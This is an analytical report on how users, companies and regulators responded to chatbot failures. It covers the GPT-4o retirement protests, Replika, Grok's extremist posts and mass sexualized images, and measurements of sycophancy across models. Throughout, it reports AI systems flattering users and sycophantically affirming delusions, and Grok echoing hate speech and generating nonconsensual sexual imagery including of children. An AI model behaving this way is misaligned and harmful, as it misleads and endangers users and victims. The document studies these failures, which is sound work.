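OpenAI gave no headcount, and estimates depend heavily on the total number of users assumed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Applying the same share to the 800 million weekly users reported in late 2025 gives 800,000. That is probably too high, because OpenAI was describing daily choices and many people do not use ChatGPT every day. But 100,000 is probably too low, since hundreds of millions of people a day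 encountered ChatGPT's default model as early as spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If ChatGPT had 300 million daily users, the same share would be 300,000 people. A few hundred thousand people on a given day therefore seems the most reasonable estimate.

The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among the people who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5 percent of daily users paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice. Supporters also complained that ChatGPT kept switching them to GPT-5, so they had to select GPT-4o again. OpenAI had made the model harder to use and then cited low use as a reason to retire it. Even so, 2 percent is a small minority, and correcting for the switching would probably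 not change that.

Subscribers also got only 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty. Platformer had argued after the August backlash that people deserved at least several months, except where a model posed a catastrophic risk. Business customers could keep GPT-4o longer, inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The same page lists GPT-5.1 as retired on March 11, so one of the two models OpenAI had offered as a replacement was gone within a month.

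Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead and retired GPT-4o. They sent thousands of messages to a live podcast featuring Altman, and some posted about canceling their subscriptions. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, citing Wired, reports that Chinese users, who needed special software to reach ChatGPT, wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. Others tried to train their own imitation of GPT-4o using the API.

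The main petition in the second protest drew more than 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI was in a stronger position than in August. It had given notice, it had newer models with adjustable warmth, and it could cite the falling use of GPT-4o. It also faced lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for deaths and other harm, although it did not give these as a reason in its announcement.

### What the campaign asked for next

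The campaign has continued, but its requests have become smaller. About thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters on February 28. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), the main petition had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. A separate petition, which asked OpenAI to release the model for noncommercial research, had only 472.

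In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the *weights* of GPT-4o, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. Failing that, it asked the company to promise not to delete them. OpenAI has not responded, according to the Chinese report. Anthropic had already made such a promise about its own models in November 2025, and when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January, it kept the model available to paying users.

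The coalition wanted the version from March 2025. This appears to be GG, which OpenAI restored in April even though Altman, its chief executive, considered it too sycophantic. He and the campaigners seem to agree that this version was unusually warm, but disagree about whether that was a fault.

Developers can also no longer use that version, which many supporters missed. OpenAI had offered the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT through its API under a name that always pointed to the latest update, but it removed that option on February 17, 2026. Wu notes that the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o left in the API dated from November 2024, before the March update.

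The remaining versions are also due to be shut down. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API on January 14, 2027. The outlet still listed a January shutdown in *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on December 4.

### Replika in 2023

In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from its Replika app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also applied to adult subscribers outside Italy, and some of them experienced it as a romantic rejection. Users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026).

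In late March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version, but did not offer it to newer users. This protected existing relationships while limiting how many new ones would form with that version. OpenAI offered GPT-4o to paying users but not free ones, so a new subscriber in September 2025 could use it for the first time and become attached to it.

Only the restoration of the feature clearly counts as a commercial correction. Luka had removed it under pressure from an Italian regulator, though the removal seems to have gone further than one country's concern about minors required. Italy still fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

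### What 54,861 Reddit posts can show

Boles was reporting on a study by De Freitas and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, that compared reactions to the two updates. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They classified the posts from the 30 days before and after each change by sentiment, main emotion and expressions of loss.

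| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Loss-related posts that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

The last column counts terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope" only in posts that expressed attachment-related loss. It does not measure how many users became ill.

The larger change on the Replika forum makes sense, because Luka marketed the app for intimate relationships, while OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a general assistant. Timing may also have contributed, because in the 30 days after each update, paying ChatGPT users could get GPT-4o back within a week, while Replika users went without the feature for most or all of that period.

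The study is good evidence that the updates upset people on these forums, but it cannot show how many ChatGPT or Replika users felt the same way. De Freitas acknowledges that Redditors are self-selecting and more likely to be heavy users, and he expects the average person to react less strongly. Because the percentages count posts rather than people, negative sentiment could also rise without anyone changing their mind, if upset users posted more and contented users posted less. And some negative posts about ChatGPT could concern usage limits or the broken switch, so the 13-point increase doesn't measure only grief.

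### Respect for adults or capture by the most attached?

A defender of the protesters could reasonably say that OpenAI took away a product that adults had chosen, paid for and used for months, and that it should have let them decide. Many understood what GPT-4o was. Some found it useful for reasons largely unrelated to flattery, and the psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Fortune that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. Campaigning for a model for over a year is also much more deliberate than clicking thumbs-up after a pleasant answer. These users had time to reflect, which matters if misaligned behavior depends on what users would want on reflection.

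The opposing view is that the people most affected by a fault became the reason for keeping it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can influence people until they actively oppose its retirement. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote more harshly that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". On this view, the strength of the protest is evidence of how attached people had become, but not much evidence of whether the attachment was good for them. Distress is also weak evidence that a change was mistaken. When the companion app Character.AI banned minors, some users called it "absolute hell", yet the researchers who report this still consider the ban much needed.

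The two views differ mainly on whether attached users can judge their own attachment. Abbey, an interviewee in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, shows why this is hard to settle. She considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion, and was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to 8. She wanted to keep the relationship but spend less time on it, so a company that only counted her daily visits, or that removed the model, would have overlooked one of those wishes.

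The experiments lend some support to the second view, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept enjoying an affirming chatbot without becoming measurably better off. But they were not clearly harmed either, so it is hard to justify overriding every adult who prefers such a chatbot. Restoring the old model unchanged was the quickest option, but advance notice, a transition period and a warm default that still disagrees when it should would have respected most of what the protesters asked for.

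The protesters also had less control over OpenAI than it may seem. They won subscribers six months of access to GPT-4o, but for most of that time the company overrode subscribers' choice of model in some sensitive conversations. OpenAI's desire for more daily users probably had a wider effect, because it influenced the versions of ChatGPT that hundreds of millions of people used, including those who never complained about losing GPT-4o.

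## Do users leave when a chatbot harms other people?

In the best-documented case, most users stayed. Grok's share of the US app market rose in January 2026, while people were using it to make sexualized pictures of women and children. Grok lost users later that year, but so much else had changed by then that the scandal is not the obvious cause. Users left ChatGPT much more visibly in February 2026, over a military contract rather than anything the chatbot had written.

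Users who disliked Bing's hostility or GPT-4o's flattery could threaten to switch to another chatbot, but many of Grok's victims could not. Grok's account on X replies publicly when someone tags it, so it can insult or digitally undress people who have never used it. These people have no Grok subscription to cancel, and economists call this kind of harm an external cost.

### Two failures in 2025

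For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok's X account brought up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

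According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change, said that someone had got around its review of prompt edits, and promised further checks. IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on each change. But The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, so either its review was easy to get around or the explanation was incomplete.

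The next failure came less than two months later. Late on July 7, xAI updated the code behind Grok's X account, and the following day the account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the replies. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

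xAI apologized in the night of July 11 to 12. It said the update had accidentally brought back some old instructions, and that it had run experiments to find out which lines were to blame. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that in its reply, and a third to answer like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to set aside its values in order to be engaging, and to echo whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech. It removed the old code and published the new prompt.

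Instructions to match a post's tone would explain why Grok agreed with extremists, but they don't easily explain the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, sometimes appeared without prompting. The line about political correctness may account for some of those, but praising Hitler goes far beyond being politically incorrect. xAI's account also suggests that the lines were left in by accident, although Musk had advertised a "significantly" better Grok a few days earlier, and Neumann and colleagues found that xAI edited the prompt several times that week. xAI is probably right about which lines made things worse, but its account doesn't fully explain why so little was enough to make the model behave this way.

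Some users wanted the old behavior back. They mocked the fix and called for the return of "MechaHitler". One complained that xAI had lobotomized Grok, as Bing and Replika users had complained about those chatbots.

The venture capital firm a16z found that Grok's mobile use grew by nearly 40 percent that July. But xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9 and animated companions with adult options on July 14, so the growth is weak evidence of how people felt about the posts. Some users may have left in disgust while more joined for the companions.

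### Eleven days of pictures

On December 28, 2025, Grok generated and posted a picture of two young girls in sexualized clothing. xAI said nothing for days. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) points out that Grok wrote the "apology" in circulation, which estimated the girls' ages at 12 to 16, only in response to a user's request.

The next day, X gave users a feature for editing real photographs, according to an Independent article carried by Newswav. People used it to undress strangers in photos, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. The Daily Aus reports in *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* that Musk joined in at first by reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

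The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the Grok account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or 85 percent of everything it generated. The five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) attributes the difference to Grok's built-in social network, which distributed its pictures and which other chatbots lacked.

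Two later counts covered more of the period. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the account's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found that 65 percent were sexualized. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that, at that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over the 11 days were sexualized, including an estimated 23,000 that showed children. The center's total is higher partly because it included men and children.

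Some of the three million pictures may not have had a victim. The center counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it warned that it had not looked at the prompts or original photos or established who had consented. Some people presumably edited pictures of themselves. But even if nine in ten of the images were harmless, 300,000 would still have been harmful.

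Many of the people in the pictures told Nolan that X had not responded to their reports. One was Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, who said that users had turned photos from her profile into explicit images, some of which made her look like a minor. Being a paying X customer gave her no leverage. She said that X took away her paid status without a refund after she complained publicly. If she had closed her account, strangers could have kept altering her photos.

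Most Grok users were also men, unlike most of the people in the pictures. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, reports that men made up 82 percent of Grok's weekly users over the previous six months.

### A paywall, then a block

On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. In theory, X could then identify abusers more easily from their card details. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that people could give false details, and that the measure put no real limits on the model. Nolan also quotes the British prime minister's spokesperson, who complained that making unlawful pictures had merely become "a premium service". St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified subscribers.

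The paywall applied only on X, and the separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

Governments moved quickly. The European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok the day before the paywall. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, announced an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened one on January 14. Three US senators and a coalition of 28 civil society groups also urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Removal could have hurt xAI's business even if no users chose to leave. The companies do not seem to have removed the apps, since people kept downloading Grok in the following months.

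Later on January 14, X announced a stronger measure. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reports that X had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to all users, including subscribers. X would also stop all users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear where that was illegal.

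Under the test used earlier, a change is a commercial correction only if the law did not specifically require it. The second of these measures was not one, because X explicitly tied it to local law. The paywall probably was, since no regulator is known to have asked for it and the British government called it "insulting" to victims. The worldwide block on editing is harder to classify, because it covered places that may not have required it, but X imposed it only after two national bans and several investigations. No account of those two weeks describes a revolt by Grok's own users, so governments, victims and the press did much more than customers to bring about the change.

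The block was also incomplete. Malaysia's communications minister said the next day that X's steps were "not done in totality". In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the new rules and found that it sometimes sexualized pictures even when they told it the subject did not consent. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that in these tests Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that the public X account was no longer producing as many of these images. xAI had therefore restricted Grok's public posts much more thoroughly than the chatbot people used in private.

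### Did Grok lose users?

Reuters, citing the app-data firm Apptopia, put Grok's US share at 14 percent in December 2025 and 17.8 percent in January 2026. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), Apptopia's own brief, gives lower figures, with Grok's share of daily app users at 12 percent in December and 15.2 percent in January.

The two sets of figures almost certainly describe the same users. In Blacker's January data, ChatGPT has 45.3 percent, Gemini 25.2 percent and Grok 15.2 percent, a total of 85.7 percent. If those three apps were the whole market, Grok's share would be 17.7 percent (15.2 divided by 85.7). Reuters therefore seems to have used a version that compared only the three largest apps, and rounding can explain the remaining difference of a tenth of a point. In both sets of figures, Grok's share grew by a little over a quarter in one month.

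The wider series, which covers seven apps, continued as follows.

| US share of daily app users, 2026 | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | about 42% | 38.7% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% |

Kantrowitz reports that downloads also rose, from around 500,000 a day in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as the scandal broke. AppMagic, another data firm, counted more than 20 million downloads in January. Aigazine (2026), citing Similarweb estimates, gives a lower figure of 16 million but reports that Grok's monthly users rose from 47 million to 60 million. Commercial estimates of app use often differ this much, and these all point to an increase.

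It would be easy to conclude that the pictures attracted people, but at least four other things could have raised the numbers.

Grok was already growing, from a US share of 1.6 percent a year earlier, but Apptopia's briefs give conflicting figures for the months before the scandal. The April edition puts Grok's share at 8 percent in September, while the March edition puts it at 12 percent in August. If the April edition is right, Grok was gaining about 1.3 points a month before the scandal, and if the March edition is right, it made no net gain between August and December. Either way, the 3.2-point jump in January was unusual.

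Publicity is another possibility. Grok was in the news every day for two weeks, and some people presumably downloaded it out of curiosity.

The paywall may also have inflated the download count. Once X started charging for image generation, people who wanted free images had a reason to install the separate Grok app, whose downloads Apptopia measures. Some of the apparent newcomers could have been existing Grok users moving from X. But downloads also seem to have risen before January 9, so this can't be the whole explanation.

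Finally, a chatbot's market share can rise because a competitor is shrinking. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, links Gemini's growth to its new model, Gemini 3, and a popular image generator, Nano Banana Pro. If Gemini was drawing people away from ChatGPT, Grok's share could have risen without any change in Grok's own audience. But Grok's downloads and monthly users also increased, so this is a minor factor at most.

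The evidence that existing users did not leave in large numbers is stronger than the evidence about why new users came. According to Apptopia's March edition, Grok's churn, the rate at which users stop using the app, fell by seven percentage points from August to about 36 percent in February, and the average daily user spent nearly 22 minutes in the app, up from less than 14. X's own audience also grew, from 520 million monthly users in December to 550 million in March, according to company filing figures reported by Social Media Today (2026). A boycott would be visible in numbers of this size, although they could easily hide a few users leaving on principle.

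Grok's decline started in March, when its share fell to 13.5 percent. The market grew by about 5 percent, so this works out to roughly 7 percent fewer daily users. Apptopia's July brief reports that Grok's US daily users had dropped 28.2 percent since April. Grok's share was down to 8.7 percent by June, though Apptopia had added Meta AI to the comparison by then, which lowers every other app's share. Grok's downloads fell from over 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic figures in Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026).

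Could this have been a delayed punishment? Republic World attributes much of the January surge to the image feature and says that interest faded after xAI restricted it. If that is right, Grok lost downloads because it had become somewhat less harmful, which is the opposite of a penalty for harm. April's figure also works out at about 277,000 downloads a day, well below the 500,000 or so before the scandal, so something besides the end of a craze was probably going on. (The two numbers may come from different firms, so the comparison is rough.)

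Competition is a more likely reason why people left Grok. Claude's US audience grew very fast in March, and the proportion of Grok users who also used Claude had risen by 171 percent since January, to 11.1 percent, according to Apptopia's June brief. The people leaving Grok were mostly casual users. From June, the whole category was also shrinking. In August, when xAI released Grok 4.6, downloads rose 16.6 percent and daily users rose 1.9 percent, but the time each user spent in the app fell 13.5 percent, according to Apptopia's September brief. The new model brought some people back, which suggests that the product was at least part of the problem.

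All of these figures are for phone apps, so they miss people who use Grok inside X. They also make Grok look more widespread than it is. Microsoft's Copilot had a smaller share than Grok in Apptopia's data, but the Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 17 percent of US adults surveyed in February said they ever used Copilot, and only 8 percent said they ever used Grok.

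Few businesses use Grok, and few Americans pay for it. Republic World cites an Enterprise Technology Research study in which 7 percent of companies were actively using it, and a Recon Analytics survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174 percent were paying for it in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than 6 percent for ChatGPT. Neither figure comes with an earlier one for comparison, so they don't show whether the pictures drove customers away. Some employers may have avoided Grok because the pictures made it hard to justify to their staff, but it may also have started late in a market where rivals were better at coding and office work.

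SpaceX, which acquired xAI early in 2026, disclosed mixed financial results before selling shares to the public. Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, report that it had set aside more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images. They also report that revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose by $177 million in the first quarter of the year, which included the scandal, and that Grok ended the quarter with 1.9 million paying subscribers. Advertising sales fell by $100 million. The company blamed an overhaul of its tools for advertisers, and it is hard to tell whether some advertisers stayed away because of the images.

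SpaceX's AI revenue then grew by 247 percent in the second quarter, but this growth is a poor measure of Grok's popularity. ICT Business attributes it to contracts for computing power as well as subscriptions, and Anthropic was one of the customers.

Most of the cost traceable to the pictures is therefore legal. In April, SpaceX warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images (The Star, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). In its May filing, the company acknowledged that "Spicy" mode, a setting for sexual content, carried "heightened risks, including reputational harm" (MLex, 2026).

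### The rush to delete ChatGPT

Users can leave a chatbot because they are angry about what happens to other people. On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people spreading the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posting instructions for moving to Claude.

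US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in a day on February 28, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose 775 percent, and Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store.

Uninstalls rose 295 percent, to nearly four times the previous day's number, but Sensor Tower, the data firm Lee works for, did not publish the number it started from. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app each day, about four in 10,000 did so that Saturday, which OpenAI would hardly notice. If one in 100 normally does, about 4 percent of users left in a day, which would be disastrous.

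Lee's other figures suggest a situation much closer to the first case. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13 percent that Saturday, but some of that drop was probably due to the weekend, because usage was only 2 percent below the previous week. She reports a larger fall of 17 percent in website visits, but she seems to be comparing a Sunday with a Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

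People deleted ChatGPT because of a company policy. The chatbot gave the same kinds of answers on Saturday as on Friday, and no change to its training or system prompt would have satisfied these users. Altman argued that the contract contained the same limits Anthropic had wanted, though he later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", as Futurism reports.

The rise in uninstalls lasted for weeks and then subsided. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism, ChatGPT uninstalls were up 413 percent from a year earlier in March and 132 percent in April. Some of that increase came from growth in the number of users, which was up 78 percent in April, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. If both figures cover the same countries, monthly uninstalls per user were perhaps two or three times as high as a year earlier in March, and about 30 percent higher in April.

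ChatGPT's share of US app users kept falling after the deal, but it had already been falling for months. It dropped about 3.3 points in February, almost entirely before the deal, and about 3.3 points again in March. ChatGPT's downloads rose 8 percent in March. By May it had lost 12 percent of its US daily users since the start of the year, but that decline began the previous autumn, and Gemini was a major reason for it. Worldwide, ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Any lasting loss from the boycott was too small to distinguish from the older trend.

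Claude kept its gains for longer. Its US share reached 16.6 percent in July before slipping to 14.4 percent in August. Apptopia credits better products and advertising for most of the early growth, which had begun in January, and doubts that Claude was taking ChatGPT's mobile users at all. In May, 65.8 percent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from January. However, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the following month, so some had partly switched.

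The ChatGPT boycott was small, but nothing comparable happened to Grok in January 2026. One reason may be that ChatGPT's users had an obvious alternative in a rival with a similar product, which had just turned down the contract they objected to. The contract also involved every subscriber's money, while Grok users who had never used it to undress people in pictures could blame the pictures on others. ChatGPT also had a very broad audience, many of whom were bound to dislike a deal with the Pentagon. People still using Grok by January had already stayed after the "MechaHitler" incident, and those most upset by the pictures had probably never installed it.

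## How fast were the repairs, and did the misbehavior return?

In the best-known cases, companies usually acted within two weeks of the fault becoming public. Changing the model itself took months, and in some cases it is unclear whether they ever did. Some of the misbehavior also came back. Flattery is the only one of these faults that researchers have measured often enough to track over time. OpenAI's figures show a large drop in ChatGPT's flattery in August 2025, but independent tests still find plenty of flattery in models released in 2026.

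### Seven cases by the calendar

All times in the table run from the earliest known date of the fault.

| Case and onset | Public notice | First mitigation | Lasting repair | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 23, 2016 | within a day | within a day | none | withdrawal |
| Bing's Sydney, by November 23, 2022 | about 12 weeks | 86 days | no clear date | usage cap, later some retraining |
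| Gemini's pictures of people, early February 2024 | under 3 weeks | about 3 weeks | nearly 7 months | feature removal, then a new image model |
| GPT-4o's April update, April 24, 2025 | within a day | 3 days | 105 days | prompt change, rollback, retraining |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 14, 2025 | same day | same day | same day | prompt change |
| Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, July 7, 2025 | next day | about 16 hours | 5 to 8 days | replies switched off, prompt changes |
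| Grok's sexualized pictures, December 28, 2025 | within days | 12 days | none shown | paywall, partial feature removal |

Two rows depend heavily on the choice of start date. Microsoft's first mitigation took 10 days, not 86, if counted from Bing's public launch. If GPT-4o's flattery began with the March 27 update, OpenAI took 31 days to mitigate it and 133 days to replace the model with GPT-5. Subscribers could still switch back to GPT-4o until 295 days after the April release.

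### Quick repairs and shallow repairs

A company in a hurry changes what it can without retraining the model, such as the prompt, a usage cap or access to a feature. These fixes don't change what the model has learned, so the behavior can return when someone rewords a request or uses another version of the product, as happened with Grok's private chatbot after X's block.

A fast repair can also be thorough. A rollback replaces the model itself in about a day, and is as good as the version it restores. A prompt change can be a complete repair if the prompt caused the fault, as seems to have happened with the "white genocide" replies. But a company has to know the cause to choose the right repair, and in the first few days it often doesn't, so it will sensibly start with a change that is easy to make and undo.

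A company may stop after a cheaper first fix, because much of the outside pressure for a more expensive repair disappears once users stop posting screenshots. This doesn't always happen, since OpenAI did retrain its models after the rollback.

### Why famous failures make correction look fast

These seven cases are in the table because they became scandals, and a fault becomes a scandal partly because it is easy to see. The company can also quickly confirm such a fault and tell when it is gone. As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot's maker took 3 days to fix each of 10 blatant faults and 300 days to fix each of 90 subtle ones, the average repair would take about 270 days. Someone who knew only about the blatant faults, because those made the news, would estimate 3 days.

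Faults that a company never repairs also skew the average, because they have no repair time to include. Three of the seven cases have no clear date of lasting repair, and leaving them out would make the companies look faster than they were. The less famous Claude Code complaints took about six weeks to resolve, which tends to support the suspicion that repairs are slower than they appear.

### Did ChatGPT become less flattering?

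GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had its models answer conversations that resembled real ones, scored the answers for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. It then tested the finished models on a fixed set of messages that might provoke a bad answer. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040, which is 72 percent lower.

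The company also checked random samples of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

The figures from real traffic are more persuasive because they don't depend on OpenAI's choice of test messages. But OpenAI did not say how common sycophancy was originally. A 69 percent reduction would leave 3.1 percent of answers sycophantic if the original rate was 10 percent, and 0.31 percent if it was 1 percent. It is also unclear from the card whether OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and to produce the test results. If it did, the models may partly have learned what that method penalizes, and other kinds of flattery could have fallen less.

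The improvement is hard to track after that because OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) give no sycophancy score. They do report on related behavior, including how the models respond to signs of delusion or mania and whether they encourage emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

Those results have gone up and down. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model released in November, did slightly worse than the October version on fixed tests of both mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version. These tests are deliberately hard and typically use very long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models.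 Early measurements from real traffic also suggested that the new model did worse on emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence.

Although the warmer manner is an obvious possible cause, OpenAI did not blame it. GPT-5.1 Thinking also showed a high-confidence improvement on emotional reliance in real traffic, despite doing slightly worse on the fixed test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows an improvement that later releases only partly kept. GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable answers in 83.6 percent of difficult conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.2 in 93.6 percent, GPT-5.3 in 88.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 87.8 percent. The last difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI had acknowledged the decline from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 when it released GPT-5.3, but said it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm during live tests.

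OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The tests used simulated users who adapt to what the model writes, which probably captures a long, troubled conversation better than a fixed script. But none of these tests would catch a chatbot that praised a cheerful user's hopeless business plan.

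### What outsiders found

In June and early July 2025, about two months after the rollback, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. A version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results. The researchers looked for excessive agreement and praise, and separately for support of delusional beliefs.

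They found familiar kinds of sycophancy in every model from both companies, and concluded that all of them except OpenAI's o3 struggled with it to some degree. Support for delusions was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Usually, a model would first disagree and suggest the user seek help, then become encouraging after the user ignored the suggestion for a few turns. When an added system prompt told it to emphasize empathy, even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed an oncologist was poisoning them.

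This exercise is good evidence that the fault was not confined to the update OpenAI had withdrawn, but poor evidence of how often real users encountered it, because the scenarios were unusual and the researchers considered the absolute scores meaningless. The judge was a Claude model and might have favored Claude, although its harsh result for Claude Opus 4 makes a strong bias less likely. GPT-5 was not yet available. OpenAI (2025), the parallel report, said GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic, but that was OpenAI's own assessment.

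Later comparisons across many models are less encouraging than OpenAI's figures. Conlon and Schwardmann also applied their count of arguments for and against the user's leaning to a wider range of models, and every model favored the user. The first few chatbots were moderately less one-sided than later ones, but since 2024 there was only a small upward trend, which could easily be chance (p = 0.136). They found no significant trend in agreement or flattery either. A year of public criticism had therefore not visibly reduced sycophancy across the industry, though it was not clearly getting worse.

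*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, which was statistically indistinguishable from the Gemini 2.0 score. The rise was real but modest. In random pairs of answers from the first two generations, the Gemini 2.5 answer would be the more sycophantic one 19 percentage points more often than the Gemini 2.0 answer. The increase was concentrated in certain categories and variants, so some users could have noticed a clear worsening while others noticed nothing.

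The most useful results for the newest models are still those from *FIGS*, where failure rates with an ordinary prompt ranged from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

OpenAI reports a drop of more than two-thirds, while Conlon and Schwardmann find no improvement. One reason for the difference is that OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which was notorious for flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a trend across many companies, which can hide one company's improvement.

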